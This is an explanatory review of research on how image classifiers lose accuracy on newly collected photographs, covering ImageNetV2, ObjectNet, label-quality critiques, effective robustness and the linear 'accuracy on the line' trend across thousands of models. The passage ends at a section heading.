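# Natural distribution shift in image classifiers and the "accuracy on the line" finding

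## ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet: testing classifiers on newly collected photographs

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns one name from a fixed list of classes, such as "goldfish" or "pier". Developers train a model on a large set of labelled photographs, called the training set, using an optimisation procedure that adjusts the model's internal numbers until most of its answers match the labels. To check whether the model also works on new photographs, they score it on a held-out test set, which contains labelled photographs from the same source that were not used in training. The share of correct answers is the model's accuracy.

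ImageNet, a collection of web photographs released in 2009, has long been the standard source of images for classifiers. The most commonly used version has 1,000 classes and a 50,000-image validation set, which most researchers treat as the test set.

If test images are drawn at random from some source, a classifier's accuracy on them will be close to its accuracy on all other images from that source. With 10,000 test images, the margin is about one percentage point. This statistical guarantee does not extend to photographs from elsewhere, so researchers distinguish between in-distribution (ID) accuracy, measured on test images from the same source as the training images, and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy, measured on images that come from a different source or were selected differently.

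The difference between the two sets of images is a distribution shift. A shift is synthetic when it comes from altering existing images, for example with noise, blur or adversarial changes (small alterations computed to fool a model). It is natural when it comes from how people took or selected unmodified photographs. Synthetic shifts are easy to produce and describe exactly, while natural shifts are much harder to describe but closer to those that occur when a classifier is in use.

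### A second ImageNet

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new ImageNet test set, ImageNetV2, and tried to avoid any distribution shift by repeating the original procedure as closely as its documentation allowed. They did the same for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of very small images in ten classes, and called the new set CIFAR-10.1. They had first tried the idea on that benchmark in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018).

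ImageNet's makers had searched the photo site Flickr and paid crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to pick out the pictures that showed each class. Recht and colleagues repeated the searches, kept to photographs uploaded in about the same years, and showed workers grids of 48 candidates, asking them to select every image containing the class, whatever else was in it. At least ten workers saw each image. An image's selection frequency is the fraction of those workers who selected it, a rough measure of how readily people see the class in the picture. Each grid also contained some original validation images, so the team could estimate the distribution of selection frequencies for each class in the old set and draw new images to match. If 40 percent of the old goldfish pictures had selection frequencies between 0.6 and 0.8, four of the ten new goldfish pictures would come from that range.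 After the team checked for wrong labels by hand, ImageNetV2 had 10,000 images, ten per class.

Every model lost accuracy, between 11 and 14 percentage points on ImageNetV2 and between 3 and 15 on CIFAR-10.1. The best ImageNet model of the time fell from 82.9 to 72.2 percent. Its top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as right if the correct label is among the model's five best guesses, fell from 96 to 90 percent, about the level of the best entry in the 2013 ImageNet contest.

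The order of the models hardly changed, though. AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the deep-learning boom, ranked 64th on both sets, and ResNet-152, a widely used network with 152 layers, ranked 21st on both. A straight line describes the relation well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

ResNet-152 scored 78.3 on the original images and 67.0 on the new ones, close to the 66.7 that the formula predicts. Moritz Hardt's book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* treats this as a general pattern, in which models keep their ranking across datasets although their accuracy changes even between similar ones. For example, the main ImageNet-era designs ranked in the same order after training from scratch on ImageNot, a set of noisy web images built to resemble ImageNet only in size.

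To find the cause of the drop, Recht and colleagues split it into three parts. Write A(S) for a model's accuracy on the old test set and A(D) for its accuracy on the whole source behind that set, with A(S′) and A(D′) for the new set and its source. Then

A(S) − A(S′) = [A(S) − A(D)] + [A(D) − A(D′)] + [A(D′) − A(S′)]

The first bracket is the adaptivity gap, the amount by which the old score overstates a model's accuracy because researchers spent years choosing designs that did well on those same images. The second is the distribution gap between the two sources. The third is sampling error, which is very unlikely to exceed two percentage points with 10,000 images, so adaptivity and distribution are the remaining candidates to explain the drop in accuracy.

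Separating these explanations requires comparing models from different years. If tuning had fitted the models to quirks of the old images, the newest models would have benefited most, because they had the most tuning behind them. Gains on the old set would then have shrunk on the new one, and the slope of the line would have been below 1. Instead, from AlexNet to the best model of 2018, accuracy rose 26.4 points on the old images and 28.2 on the new. On CIFAR-10, where experiments take little compute and researchers have probably tuned harder, the slope is 1.69. Recht and colleagues point out that this argument can't rule out tuning that inflated every model's score by the same amount, which would have lowered the line without changing its slope. Only a fresh random sample from the original source could reveal such an effect, and they knew of no such sample for either benchmark.

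"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" shows how easily a distribution gap arises. It presents two more versions of ImageNetV2, drawn from the same pool of Flickr candidates, that differ from the first only in the rule for choosing images.

| Version | Rule for choosing ten images per class | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MatchedFrequency (the standard ImageNetV2) | match the old set's frequencies | 0.73 | −11.8 |
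| Threshold0.7 | any image with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 |
| TopImages | the ten highest frequencies | 0.93 | +2.1 |

The choice of rule changed accuracy by 14 points, about the same as the gap between the best and worst convolutional networks (then the dominant design) that came after AlexNet. The original set's average selection frequency was 0.71, so the matched version should have been slightly easier, if anything, but models scored 12 points lower on it than on the original.

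### Noise in the matching

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) attributes most of the unexplained accuracy drop on ImageNetV2 to how its images were matched to ImageNet's. Ten workers' judgments give only a rough estimate of how often workers in general would select an image. Suppose an image from the raw Flickr pool and one from ImageNet both have an estimate of 0.75. Because many candidates in the Flickr pool are poor, the Flickr image is probably a weaker one that was judged by generous workers. The ImageNet image has already been through one round of selection, so it is more likely a stronger one that was judged by strict workers. Matching images by these estimates therefore tends to pair an ImageNet image with a harder Flickr image.

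Their analogy uses a pile of trick coins that always land heads and a pile of fair coins. If you flip every coin ten times and keep only the fair coins that landed heads each time, those coins have the same record as the trick coins, but each still has only a 50% chance of landing heads on the next flip.

A toy model puts a size on the effect. Let the true selection frequencies in the Flickr pool follow a Beta(α, β) distribution, one of a standard family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1, and let those in ImageNet follow Beta(α + 1, β), which sits slightly higher. If n workers rate each image, matching on their readings produces a mixture:

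n/(n + α + β) × ImageNet's distribution + (α + β)/(n + α + β) × Flickr's distribution

With n = 10 and α = β = 2, the weights are 10/14 and 4/14, so five sevenths of the new set follows the intended distribution and two sevenths follows the raw Flickr distribution. The true selection frequencies then average 0.57, but the measured frequencies average 0.60, exactly matching ImageNet, so the problem can't be detected from the data used for the matching. Using forty workers per image would cut the Flickr share to one eleventh, but no finite number of workers would eliminate it.

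Engstrom and colleagues measured the bias by collecting ratings from 40 new workers per image, with old and new photographs mixed in the same grids. The old images averaged 85.2 percent and the new ones 80.7, compared with 71 and 73 in the first study. Better pay and a screening requirement for workers probably explain the higher averages, but they are unlikely to explain the reversal, since workers could not tell which set an image came from. The first study's raw data also suggested bias. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with ratings from five workers per image instead of ten, the accuracy gap grew from 12 to 14 points.

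They then reweighted ImageNetV2 so that its selection frequencies matched the old set's. Using the uncorrected 40-worker readings, the average drop shrank from 11.7 to 5.7 points. Those readings are noisy too, so a weaker form of the same bias remained. They estimated this bias with the jackknife, a standard method that recomputes the result with one worker left out at a time. Correcting for it reduced the drop to 4.6 points, and a full statistical model of the noise reduced it to 3.6, plus or minus 1.5. The last figure depends on the curves they assumed, although it changed little when they varied the number of free parameters. They suspect that differences between habitually strict and habitually lenient workers, which the model ignores, explain some of the remaining drop.

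The correction also weakens Recht and colleagues' argument that newer models gain more on the new images than on the original ones, because the adjusted line has a slope of 1.01, with an uncertainty of 0.09. There is still no sign of the diminishing returns that overfitting would cause. The correction explains why the ImageNetV2 photographs were harder than intended, but it doesn't change which of them each model classifies correctly, or the finding that accuracy drops steeply as selection frequency falls.

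### Household objects in odd places

ImageNetV2 was designed to match the original ImageNet as closely as possible. In 2019, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues deliberately varied the rotation of objects, their backgrounds and the camera angle in *ObjectNet*. People who post pictures online favour certain views, so a chair on Flickr usually stands upright in a typical room and is seen from a typical angle. A classifier can exploit these regularities without learning much about chairs.

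For ObjectNet, crowd workers photographed objects in their own homes. A phone app displayed the name of an object, without an example, and randomly assigned one of four rooms, one of three viewpoints and one of 50 rotations. It showed the rotation as a box on the screen for the worker to line the object up with. Nearly 6,000 workers submitted 95,824 pictures, of which 50,000 passed the checks. These cover 313 classes of household object, 113 of which are also ImageNet classes. ObjectNet has no training set, and its licence forbids training on the images.

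Barbu and colleagues tested six ImageNet models from 2012 to 2018 on the classes that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet. Accuracy was 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet than on the same classes in ImageNet. Newer models did better on both datasets, but the gap stayed about the same.

All three controls seemed to affect accuracy, which differed between the best and worst settings by about 15 points for background, 20 for rotation and 15 for viewpoint. These effects may well be real, but the method inflates their size. Barbu and colleagues ranked the settings from best to worst separately within each class and then averaged over classes, which produces a gap even by chance. A typical class has about 160 photographs, or 40 per room, and at an accuracy near 30 percent, sampling noise alone would separate the best and worst rooms by ten or more points.

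They also tested whether the models merely needed some exposure to the new kind of picture, by retraining the last layer of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-152 on some of the ObjectNet images. Accuracy on the shared classes rose from 29 percent to 39 percent with eight training images per class, to 45 with sixteen, and to 50 with sixty-four, which used half the dataset. On eleven other datasets, eight images per class typically raised accuracy by about 37 points. A few training images per class were therefore not enough to solve the problem. Because only the last layer changed, the test evaluates the visual features the network had learned from ImageNet, and retraining the whole network might have worked better.

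Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, objected that the models had been tested on the wrong task, because ImageNet pictures often show one object close up, while many ObjectNet pictures show a room with several things in it. He drew a box around the labelled object in all 18,574 images of the shared classes and tested six models on the boxes alone. In his tests, the models scored 20 to 30 points higher on the boxes than on the full pictures. In one comparison, accuracy on bananas rose from 27 to 70 percent. The published ObjectNet results for full pictures were higher than his, and compared with those, using the boxes recovered 10 to 15 points of the accuracy lost between ImageNet and ObjectNet. Even on generous assumptions, Borji found a gap of at least 15 points between the two datasets.

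Cropping removes clutter, enlarges the object and takes away most of the background, which was one of ObjectNet's three controls. A flaw in the original test therefore cannot explain all of the recovered accuracy. Borji also noticed a few wrong labels, including a pillow, a skirt and a tray, and a number of objects that he judged extremely hard for people to recognise.

### How people score, and how good the labels are

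*Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) tested whether the ImageNetV2 photographs are also harder for people. If they were harder for everyone, we could learn little from the drops about classifiers in particular. The team included all four ImageNetV2 authors. The study bears on the same dispute as the work of Engstrom and colleagues but is not a reply to it, and no direct reply seems to have appeared.

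Five of the authors trained themselves on ImageNet's finer distinctions, especially dog breeds, and then labelled 1,000 old and 1,000 new images in shuffled order. An answer counted as correct if it matched any valid label for the image. Each person's two scores were within one percentage point of each other, and the best labeller scored 97.3 percent on the old images and 96.5 percent on the new. Under the same scoring, models lost between 5 and 8 points, and the best model fell from 95.5 to 89.6 percent. Five authors are a small and unusual sample, and three of them had reviewed the images more than six months earlier for a previous stage of the project. The scores of the two who had not seen the images were just as stable. With 1,000 images per set, the test could have missed a human drop of a point or two, but not one as large as the models'.

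This is consistent with the lower selection frequencies. A crowd worker paid ten cents to scan a grid of 48 pictures may pass over an unusual goldfish that a trained labeller, who in this study spent a median of 26 seconds on an image, would usually recognize. ImageNetV2 seems to contain more pictures that need careful inspection, and the models of 2020 failed on many that careful people got right. There is less evidence about human accuracy on ObjectNet. Barbu and colleagues report accuracy of about 95 percent across seven annotators but call the result preliminary, and naming the objects in a scene is a different task from choosing the single label scored as correct.

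Another criticism concerns the labels. An ImageNet picture labeled "desk" may also show a screen, a keyboard and a mug, each of them an ImageNet class, but a model that answers "screen" gets no credit. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues, 2024) attributes the ImageNetV2 drop largely to this problem. The team used multiple labels from *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer and colleagues, 2020) for the old images and their own labels from *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) for the new ones. About 16 percent of the old images and 48 percent of the new had more than one valid label. Across 315 models, accuracy fell by 6 to 14 points under the usual scoring. When any valid label counted, it fell by 0 to 11 points, and 78 models lost less than a point.

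The comparison of 16 with 48 percent is weak because the two sets were not relabelled in the same way. Beyer and colleagues sent an image to human raters only if at least one of their models disagreed with the original label. That excluded about half of the 50,000 images, so any second labels in those went unrecorded. A picture with more accepted labels is easier to get right, so relabelling the new set more thoroughly would narrow the accuracy gap even if the two sets of pictures were alike. Shankar and colleagues had the same reviewers label both sets, which makes for a fairer comparison. On their samples, as Anzaku and colleagues themselves report, the shares of images with more than one label were 30.0 and 34.4 percent, and the models still lost 5 to 8 points. This suggests that multiple labels explain part of the drop but leave a substantial part unexplained.

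Later work confirms how much such counts depend on the procedure. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled the whole ImageNet validation set with seven trained annotators and help from AI models. They found more than one valid label for 33.3 percent of the images, compared with 11.0 to 21.6 percent in four earlier efforts. About 12 percent of the original labels are wrong, and 3.8 percent of the images show none of the 1,000 classes. The corrected labels raised the accuracy of supervised ImageNet models by at most 1.2 points, and that of general-purpose models that handle text and images by 5 to 6. One plausible reason is that models trained on ImageNet learn patterns in how the dataset was labelled as well as how to recognise its objects.

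Volkov and colleagues also estimate that at least 436 labels are wrong in ImageNetV2 and, by coincidence, another 436 among the 18,574 ObjectNet images in shared classes. They took images on which two very different models agreed, counted how often the given label contradicted both, and subtracted the rate at which the pair is wrong on the corrected ImageNet. This method assumes that the pair is as accurate on the new photographs as on the old, which natural shift gives reason to doubt, so some of the labels counted as wrong may be correct. Wrong labels also lower scores on the original set, so only a difference in label error rates between the old and new sets could contribute to the drop, and relabelling the old set alone cannot measure that difference.

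Classifiers are measurably less accurate on newly collected photographs, and years of criticism have reduced the estimated drop without eliminating it. A new test set cannot explain the drop on its own, because new photographs differ from old ones in many ways at once, some of them unrecorded. Selection frequency predicts where models fail, but it only measures how often people judged that a picture matched its label. Recht and colleagues could only suggest that small objects, colour filters and unusual poses might affect it. ObjectNet records room, rotation and viewpoint, but its pictures were also taken with phone cameras, often in dim light, with hands holding the object in place. Separating such causes requires experiments that vary one at a time, or a comparison of many models that were built and trained differently.

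## Hundreds of models compared: effective robustness and accuracy on the line

Comparing many models requires a measure of robustness that is separate from general accuracy, and the simplest measures are misleading. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) illustrate the problem in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* with two hypothetical models. One scores 80 percent on the original test set and 75 percent on the new one, while the other scores 90 and 76. The second has higher OOD accuracy, but it loses 14 points where the first loses only 5. Taori and colleagues would call the first model more robust, because the second model's ten-point lead on the original test set shrinks to one point on the new one.

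Ranking models by the size of the drop doesn't work either, because more accurate models often lose fewer points. On ImageNetV2, the line Recht and colleagues fitted predicts a loss of 14 points for a model with 57 percent accuracy on ImageNet and 11 points for a model with 83 percent. Under such a ranking, any gain in ordinary accuracy would look like a gain in robustness.

### Effective and relative robustness

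Taori and colleagues instead compare each model with what is usual at its level of ID accuracy. They define a baseline function β(x), the OOD accuracy to expect from an ordinary model whose ID accuracy is x, and estimate it by fitting a line to standard models. These are models trained only on the usual ImageNet training set, with no technique meant to make them robust. Write acc₁(f) for the ID accuracy of a model f and acc₂(f) for its OOD accuracy. The effective robustness of f is

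ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

For example, a model that scores 75 percent on ImageNet and 69 percent on ImageNetV2 has an effective robustness of about 6 points, because Recht and colleagues' line predicts an ImageNetV2 accuracy of 1.11 × 75 − 20.2, or about 63 percent. On a graph with ID accuracy on the horizontal axis and OOD accuracy on the vertical, the model lies about 6 points above the line.

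A technique can move a model above the line and still make it worse. Suppose someone produced the model in this example by modifying a standard one that scored 85 and 74. The modified model would lie well above the line, but it would classify 5 percent fewer of the new photographs correctly than the original did. To catch such cases, Taori and colleagues add relative robustness, the change in OOD accuracy when an intervention turns a model f into f′:

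τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f)

Relative robustness is not enough, because a larger network usually raises OOD accuracy just by raising ID accuracy. A useful robustness intervention should score above zero on both relative and effective robustness.

*What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) instead defines effective robustness as OOD accuracy divided by ID accuracy, and notes that this differs from the older definition. The ratio is easy to read, but it still depends on ID accuracy. On the ImageNetV2 line, a standard model with 57 percent accuracy on ImageNet keeps about three quarters of that accuracy, while one with 83 percent keeps about 87 percent of it. The ratio is therefore safest for comparing models with the same ID accuracy, as the study does in part of its analysis.

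The baseline also depends on the scale of the graph. Accuracy can't go below 0 or above 100 percent, so it can follow a straight line only over a limited range. Recht and colleagues' line, for instance, predicts a negative score on ImageNetV2 for any model below 18 percent on ImageNet. Researchers therefore stretch both axes before fitting, using one of two transformations of an accuracy p, written as a fraction:

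logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

probit(p) = Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Both transformations turn 50 percent into 0 and spread out the values near the ends. On the logit scale, 90 percent becomes 2.2 and 99 percent becomes 4.6, so the step from 90 to 99 is slightly longer than the step from 50 to 90. This suits classifiers because their last few errors are the hardest to remove. Taori and colleagues use the logit scale because it gave the best fits, then convert the prediction back into percent to compute ρ.

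### 204 ImageNet models

The survey tests 204 models, most of which other groups had already published, under 213 conditions. It includes 78 standard models, 86 with a robustness intervention and 30 trained on much more data than the usual ImageNet set. (These published counts add up to only 194.) The interventions include adversarial training, which trains a model on images altered to fool it, and data augmentation, which adds distorted copies of the training images.

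Most of the test conditions are synthetic shifts, such as noise, blur and simulated fog at five strengths. The seven natural shifts are ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, four shifts drawn from two collections of video frames, and ImageNet-A, a set of web photographs that an earlier model had misclassified. When a new test set covered only some of the ImageNet classes, Taori and colleagues computed ID accuracy on those classes alone.

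The standard models lay very close to a line. Its r², the share of the variation in OOD accuracy that it explains, was 1.00 on ImageNetV2 and 0.95 on ObjectNet. On the two collections of single video frames, it was 0.95 for one and 0.83 for the other, whose categories match ImageNet's poorly. Different network designs had different accuracies, but none was much more robust than its ID accuracy predicted.

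Most of the robustness interventions, including many that worked well on altered images, also left models near the line. Among the non-standard models, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness to image corruptions and −0.05 with effective robustness to adversarial attacks. One ResNet-50, a common 50-layer network, was trained on images distorted by two augmentation methods, DeepAugment and AugMix. It classified 58 percent of corrupted images correctly, against 42 percent for an ordinary ResNet-50. On ImageNetV2, however, its effective robustness was only 0.7 points higher than the ordinary model's and still slightly below zero.

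Synthetic training did help on some natural shifts. On ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes, a larger network trained with the same two augmentation methods had an effective robustness of 11.2 points. An adversarially trained model had an effective robustness of 22.7 points and a relative robustness of 5.7. A technique that doesn't help with new photographs may therefore still help with drawings and sculptures, so anyone claiming "robustness" needs to specify the shift.

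The video tests show why both measures matter. For each video, Taori and colleagues took one anchor frame and up to 20 neighbouring frames that people had judged similar. A model got credit only if it classified all of them correctly, and its accuracy on the anchor frames alone served as the baseline. Adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one collection and 4.9 on the other. But among models built on ResNet-50, adversarial training lowered accuracy on the full sets of frames by an average of 8.5 points on the first collection and 0.7 on the second. These models were less sensitive to small changes between frames, but they made so many more mistakes on the anchor frames that the ordinary ResNet-50 was usually still the better choice.

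### The bent curve on ImageNet-A

ImageNet-A does not follow a single linear trend because of how its makers chose the images. They downloaded labelled photographs from Flickr, iNaturalist and other sites and kept only those that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet score close to the chance level of 0.5 percent on ImageNet-A. For more accurate models, each additional percentage point on ImageNet brings at least eight on ImageNet-A. Taori and colleagues therefore had to fit two lines that meet at ResNet-50.

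The bend is mostly an artefact of the filter. Images selected because one network misclassified them also tend to fool weaker networks, but accuracy rises quickly among stronger networks because the images were not selected against them. A low score on such a set is therefore weak evidence of a lasting difficulty. Accuracy initially fell less on ObjectNet and ImageNetV2, but later models closed those gaps much more slowly. Taori and colleagues point to a similar case in language processing, where the best score on Swag, a filtered test of common sense, rose from 59 to 86 percent within two months.

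### More data, and more varied data

The main exception to the pattern was training on larger and more varied datasets. Even there the gains on ImageNetV2 were small.

| Model | Additional training data | Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet images from 11,000 classes | +2.1 |
| ResNeXt models | 1 billion Instagram images | +1.5 |
| EfficientNet-L2 (NoisyStudent) | JFT-300M, 300 million images held by Google | +1.1 |
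| ResNet-101 | JFT-300M | −0.23 |

For EfficientNet-L2, the extra data reduced the drop from the 8.6 points the line predicts to 7.5. The smaller gains are also hard to distinguish from ordinary scatter. BN-Inception, a standard network trained on ImageNet alone, lies 1.0 point above the line, and the standard ResNet-50 lies 0.8 below it. The evidence for extra data comes more from such models rising above the line on several natural shifts than from any one of these figures.

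The failure of the ResNet-101 suggests that effective robustness does not depend on the number of training images. To test this, Taori and colleagues trained models on random fractions of the ImageNet training set, from 1/2 to 1/32. Accuracy fell on both test sets, but the models stayed on the line. The researchers also trained models on 500, 250 and 125 classes, compared them on the 125 classes that all the models had learned, and found the same result.

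Dataset size alone therefore did not change effective robustness, at least up to the size of ImageNet. These experiments can't rule out an effect that begins only with much larger datasets. They also don't show that more varied images improve effective robustness, since nobody measured how varied the Instagram and JFT images were, and those datasets also differ from ImageNet in their labels. Taori and colleagues suggest the diversity or quality of the labels as a possible explanation.

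### More than 3,000 models, from nearest neighbours to transformers

A survey of published ImageNet models leaves open whether the line is specific to ImageNet or to the neural networks that people choose to publish. To address both possibilities, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained many models independently on images from one source, tested each on held-out images from that source and on images from another, and plotted the two accuracies against each other on probit scales. They evaluated more than 3,000 models, including neural networks and much older methods such as logistic regression, random forests and nearest neighbours, which labels a picture by finding the most similar training pictures.

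| Training source | New test images | R² of the line | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, another re-creation of the test set | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, ImageNet pictures of the same ten classes | 0.991 | 949 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 | 219 |
| FMoW-WILDS, satellite images from 2002 to 2013 | images from 2016 to 2018, scored on the worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
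| iWildCam-WILDS, animal photos from automatic cameras | photos from cameras not used in training | 0.881 | 66 |

The last two datasets come from WILDS, a benchmark of shifts that occur in real applications. They extend the finding beyond re-created test sets, though the evidence is weaker for the wildlife photos. The R² of 0.881 is for models first trained on ImageNet. For 63 models trained on the wildlife photos from scratch, R² was 0.536, a much looser trend. Miller and colleagues also found no clear line for some shifts, including tissue images from a new hospital.

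Because they trained the models themselves, they could change one thing at a time. On CIFAR-10 they varied model size, regularisation (penalties that discourage overfitting) and the optimisation settings. They also tested networks after every pass through the training data and trained others on random samples of 1 to 80 percent of the images. Each change moved the models along the same line, with an R² of 0.99. The result held on four other shifts, including the satellite images. It agrees with Taori and colleagues' finding that more images from the same source raise accuracy without changing effective robustness. A half-trained modern network and a fully trained older method with the same ID accuracy should therefore have nearly the same OOD accuracy.

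The easiest way to move a model off the line is to replace some of its answers with random guesses, but this is useless because it lowers accuracy on both test sets. If a ten-class model has 95 percent ID and 88 percent OOD accuracy, randomizing half of its answers reduces these to 52.5 and 49 percent, and the gap shrinks from 7 points to 3.5. Miller and colleagues show that such mixtures lie above the line. Like many adversarially trained models, the mixture in this example has positive effective robustness but negative relative robustness.

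Apart from such mixtures, they knew of no model trained only on ID data that departed substantially from the line on the shifts where it was tightest. They conjecture that on CIFAR-10.1, ImageNetV2 and FMoW-WILDS, the formula

OOD accuracy = Φ(slope × Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + offset)

is correct to within one percentage point for every model trained in the usual way, by minimising its average error on the ID training set. Each shift has its own slope and offset. If the conjecture holds for a shift, the model with the best ID accuracy is also the best choice for the new images, and a new robustness technique has to place a model above the line to count as more than an ordinary gain in accuracy.

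### What classical theory allows

Earlier theory gave no reason to expect such a line. Its standard results bound the difference between a model's two accuracies by a distance between the two sources of images, D and D′:

|acc_D(f) − acc_D′(f)| ≤ d(D, D′)

One such distance is total variation, the largest difference in any event's probability between the two sources. Since some models lose 14 points on ImageNetV2, its distance from ImageNet must be about 0.14 or more. ResNet-152 scores 78.3 percent on the original images, so even the tightest such bound would allow anything from 64 to 92 percent on the new ones. Recht and colleagues' line came within half a point of the model's actual score.

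The bounds are correct, but they don't explain the surveys' finding that OOD accuracy was far below ID accuracy and still highly predictable from it. They limit how much any model's accuracy can differ between the two sets, and they predict OOD accuracy precisely only when the two sources are nearly alike.

### Newer models

Image models have changed considerably since 2021, and later surveys have found less uniform results. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) evaluated 326 publicly available models, many of them vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches. They measured the share of ID accuracy that each model kept on renditions, sketches, stylised images, edge drawings and silhouettes. Models with higher ID accuracy tended to keep a larger share. This was measured with a rank correlation, which compares only the order of the models, so it supports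 the direction of the earlier trend but not its precision. The five test sets also did not include ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet.

Some comparisons by Hesse and colleagues suggest that a model's design matters more on distribution-shifted images than on ImageNet. Transformers and convolutional networks of similar size both averaged 81 percent accuracy on ImageNet, but on the shifted images the transformers kept 62 percent of that accuracy and the convolutional networks kept 54 percent. The researchers advise caution because they could not match the two groups in every respect.

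Larger models can have higher OOD accuracy because their ID accuracy is higher, not because they are more robust. In *CNS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of image changes that grow gradually stronger, larger models had higher accuracy both ID and OOD. But within one family of transformers, DeiT3, larger models did slightly worse OOD once the analysis held ID accuracy constant, with a partial correlation of −0.36 between size and OOD accuracy.

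The most direct challenge to accuracy on the line is *Vision Transformer Neural Architecture Search for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ho, Vo and colleagues, 2025), which tested 3,000 vision transformers on eight OOD datasets and concluded that ID accuracy does not predict OOD accuracy very well. On ImageNet-D, a set of difficult computer-generated images, models with nearly equal ID accuracy differed by 8 to 10 points in OOD accuracy.

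But Ho and colleagues' study could hardly have found a strong trend. Its models fall into three groups of 1,000, and ID accuracy varies by only 0.6 to 2.3 points within each group. Taori and colleagues' standard models spanned more than 20 points, so deviations of up to a point from the line hardly affected r². Deviations of that size could hide the trend completely in a group that spans one point. The 3,000 models also come from only three training runs, because each group takes its weights from a single parent network. The large differences on ImageNet-D are real and matter when choosing between two similar transformers, but they don't contradict a line across models of widely different accuracy. The study also did not test ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet, where the evidence for the line is strongest.

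### Limits of the surveys

A close fit across many models is a correlation, so improving one measure may not improve the other. In Taori and colleagues' data, effective robustness to changes in brightness had a correlation of 0.56 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, one of the highest for any synthetic shift. But a ResNet-50 trained on images with altered brightness was 0.3 points below the ImageNetV2 line, about the same as a ResNet-50 trained without them. Miller and colleagues' experiments come closer to showing causes, but only for the factors they varied, and none of those factors explains the line's slope or height.

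The models are also not fully independent. All 78 standard models in the 2020 survey were trained on the same ImageNet training set, mostly with similar methods, and several are different sizes of the same design. The survey calculates its margins of error by resampling the models as if each were a separate draw. These margins show how precisely this collection of models determines the line, but not where a model trained on different images would fall. Miller and colleagues partly address this objection by including nearest neighbours and random forests, which share little with neural networks except the training images.

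Average accuracy can also hide failures. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025) divides OOD test sets into parts and finds large groups of related images that don't follow the overall trend. A model chosen for its ID accuracy may therefore do better on the new photographs overall but still do poorly on a particular kind of picture.

Models can lose a lot of accuracy even when R² is high, as they do on ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet. None of the 204 models in the 2020 survey came close to eliminating these losses.

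## Why the line appears and when it fails

Ordinary training does not enforce any relationship between a classifier's accuracy on old photographs and its accuracy on new ones, so the line needs an explanation. Researchers have proposed several simple mathematical explanations, each of which depends on an assumption that the known exceptions to the line help to test.

### Difficulty and skill

In 2018, *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* proposed that a test set mixes easy and hard images. If a model's accuracy on the hard images is a linear function of its accuracy on the easy ones, models' accuracies on two test sets with different shares of hard images will fall on a straight line when plotted against each other.

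Recht and colleagues later replaced the two groups with a continuous scale. Each image has a difficulty τ, each model has a skill s, and the model classifies the image correctly with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, the inverse of the probit function. A model whose skill equals an image's difficulty has a 50 percent chance of classifying it correctly, and one more unit of skill raises this to 84 percent.

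Suppose the difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Φ(s − τ) is the chance that a standard normal variable Z falls below s − τ, which is the same as the chance that Z + τ falls below s. The sum Z + τ is also normal, with mean μ and variance σ² + 1, so the model's accuracy on the whole test set is

accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

Its probit accuracy, z, is the expression inside Φ. For two test sets, the first gives s = μ₁ + z₁√(σ₁² + 1). Substituting this into the formula for the second gives

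z₂ = u × z₁ + v

u = √(σ₁² + 1) / √(σ₂² + 1)

v = (μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₂² + 1)

The equation no longer contains skill, so every model lies on the same line. The slope u depends on how widely difficulty varies in one set relative to the other, and the offset v reflects the difference in average difficulty.

For example, let σ be 1 in both sets and let the new images be harder by 0.5 on average. The slope is then 1 and the offset is −0.5/√2, or −0.354. A model with 80 percent ID accuracy has a probit accuracy of 0.842, which falls to 0.488, or 69 percent accuracy, on the new images. For a model with 90 percent ID accuracy, the probit accuracy falls from 1.282 to 0.928, or 82 percent. The better model loses 8 points and the weaker one 11, although the images became harder by the same amount for both. More accurate models also lost less on ImageNetV2.

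Recht and colleagues offer this account as an illustration, not as the true explanation. It describes each model with a single number, so no model can be unusually good at one kind of image or have positive effective robustness. The slope is also always positive, so the account cannot produce a trend in which OOD accuracy falls as ID accuracy rises.

Some evidence suggests that difficulty matters. *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (2022) introduced a "confusion score", which uses a model's class probabilities to rate how confusing an image is. OOD test sets had higher average scores than the ID test set, and error rates rose with the score. But because the score comes from models, it can't show what makes the images hard.

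### Models that make the same mistakes

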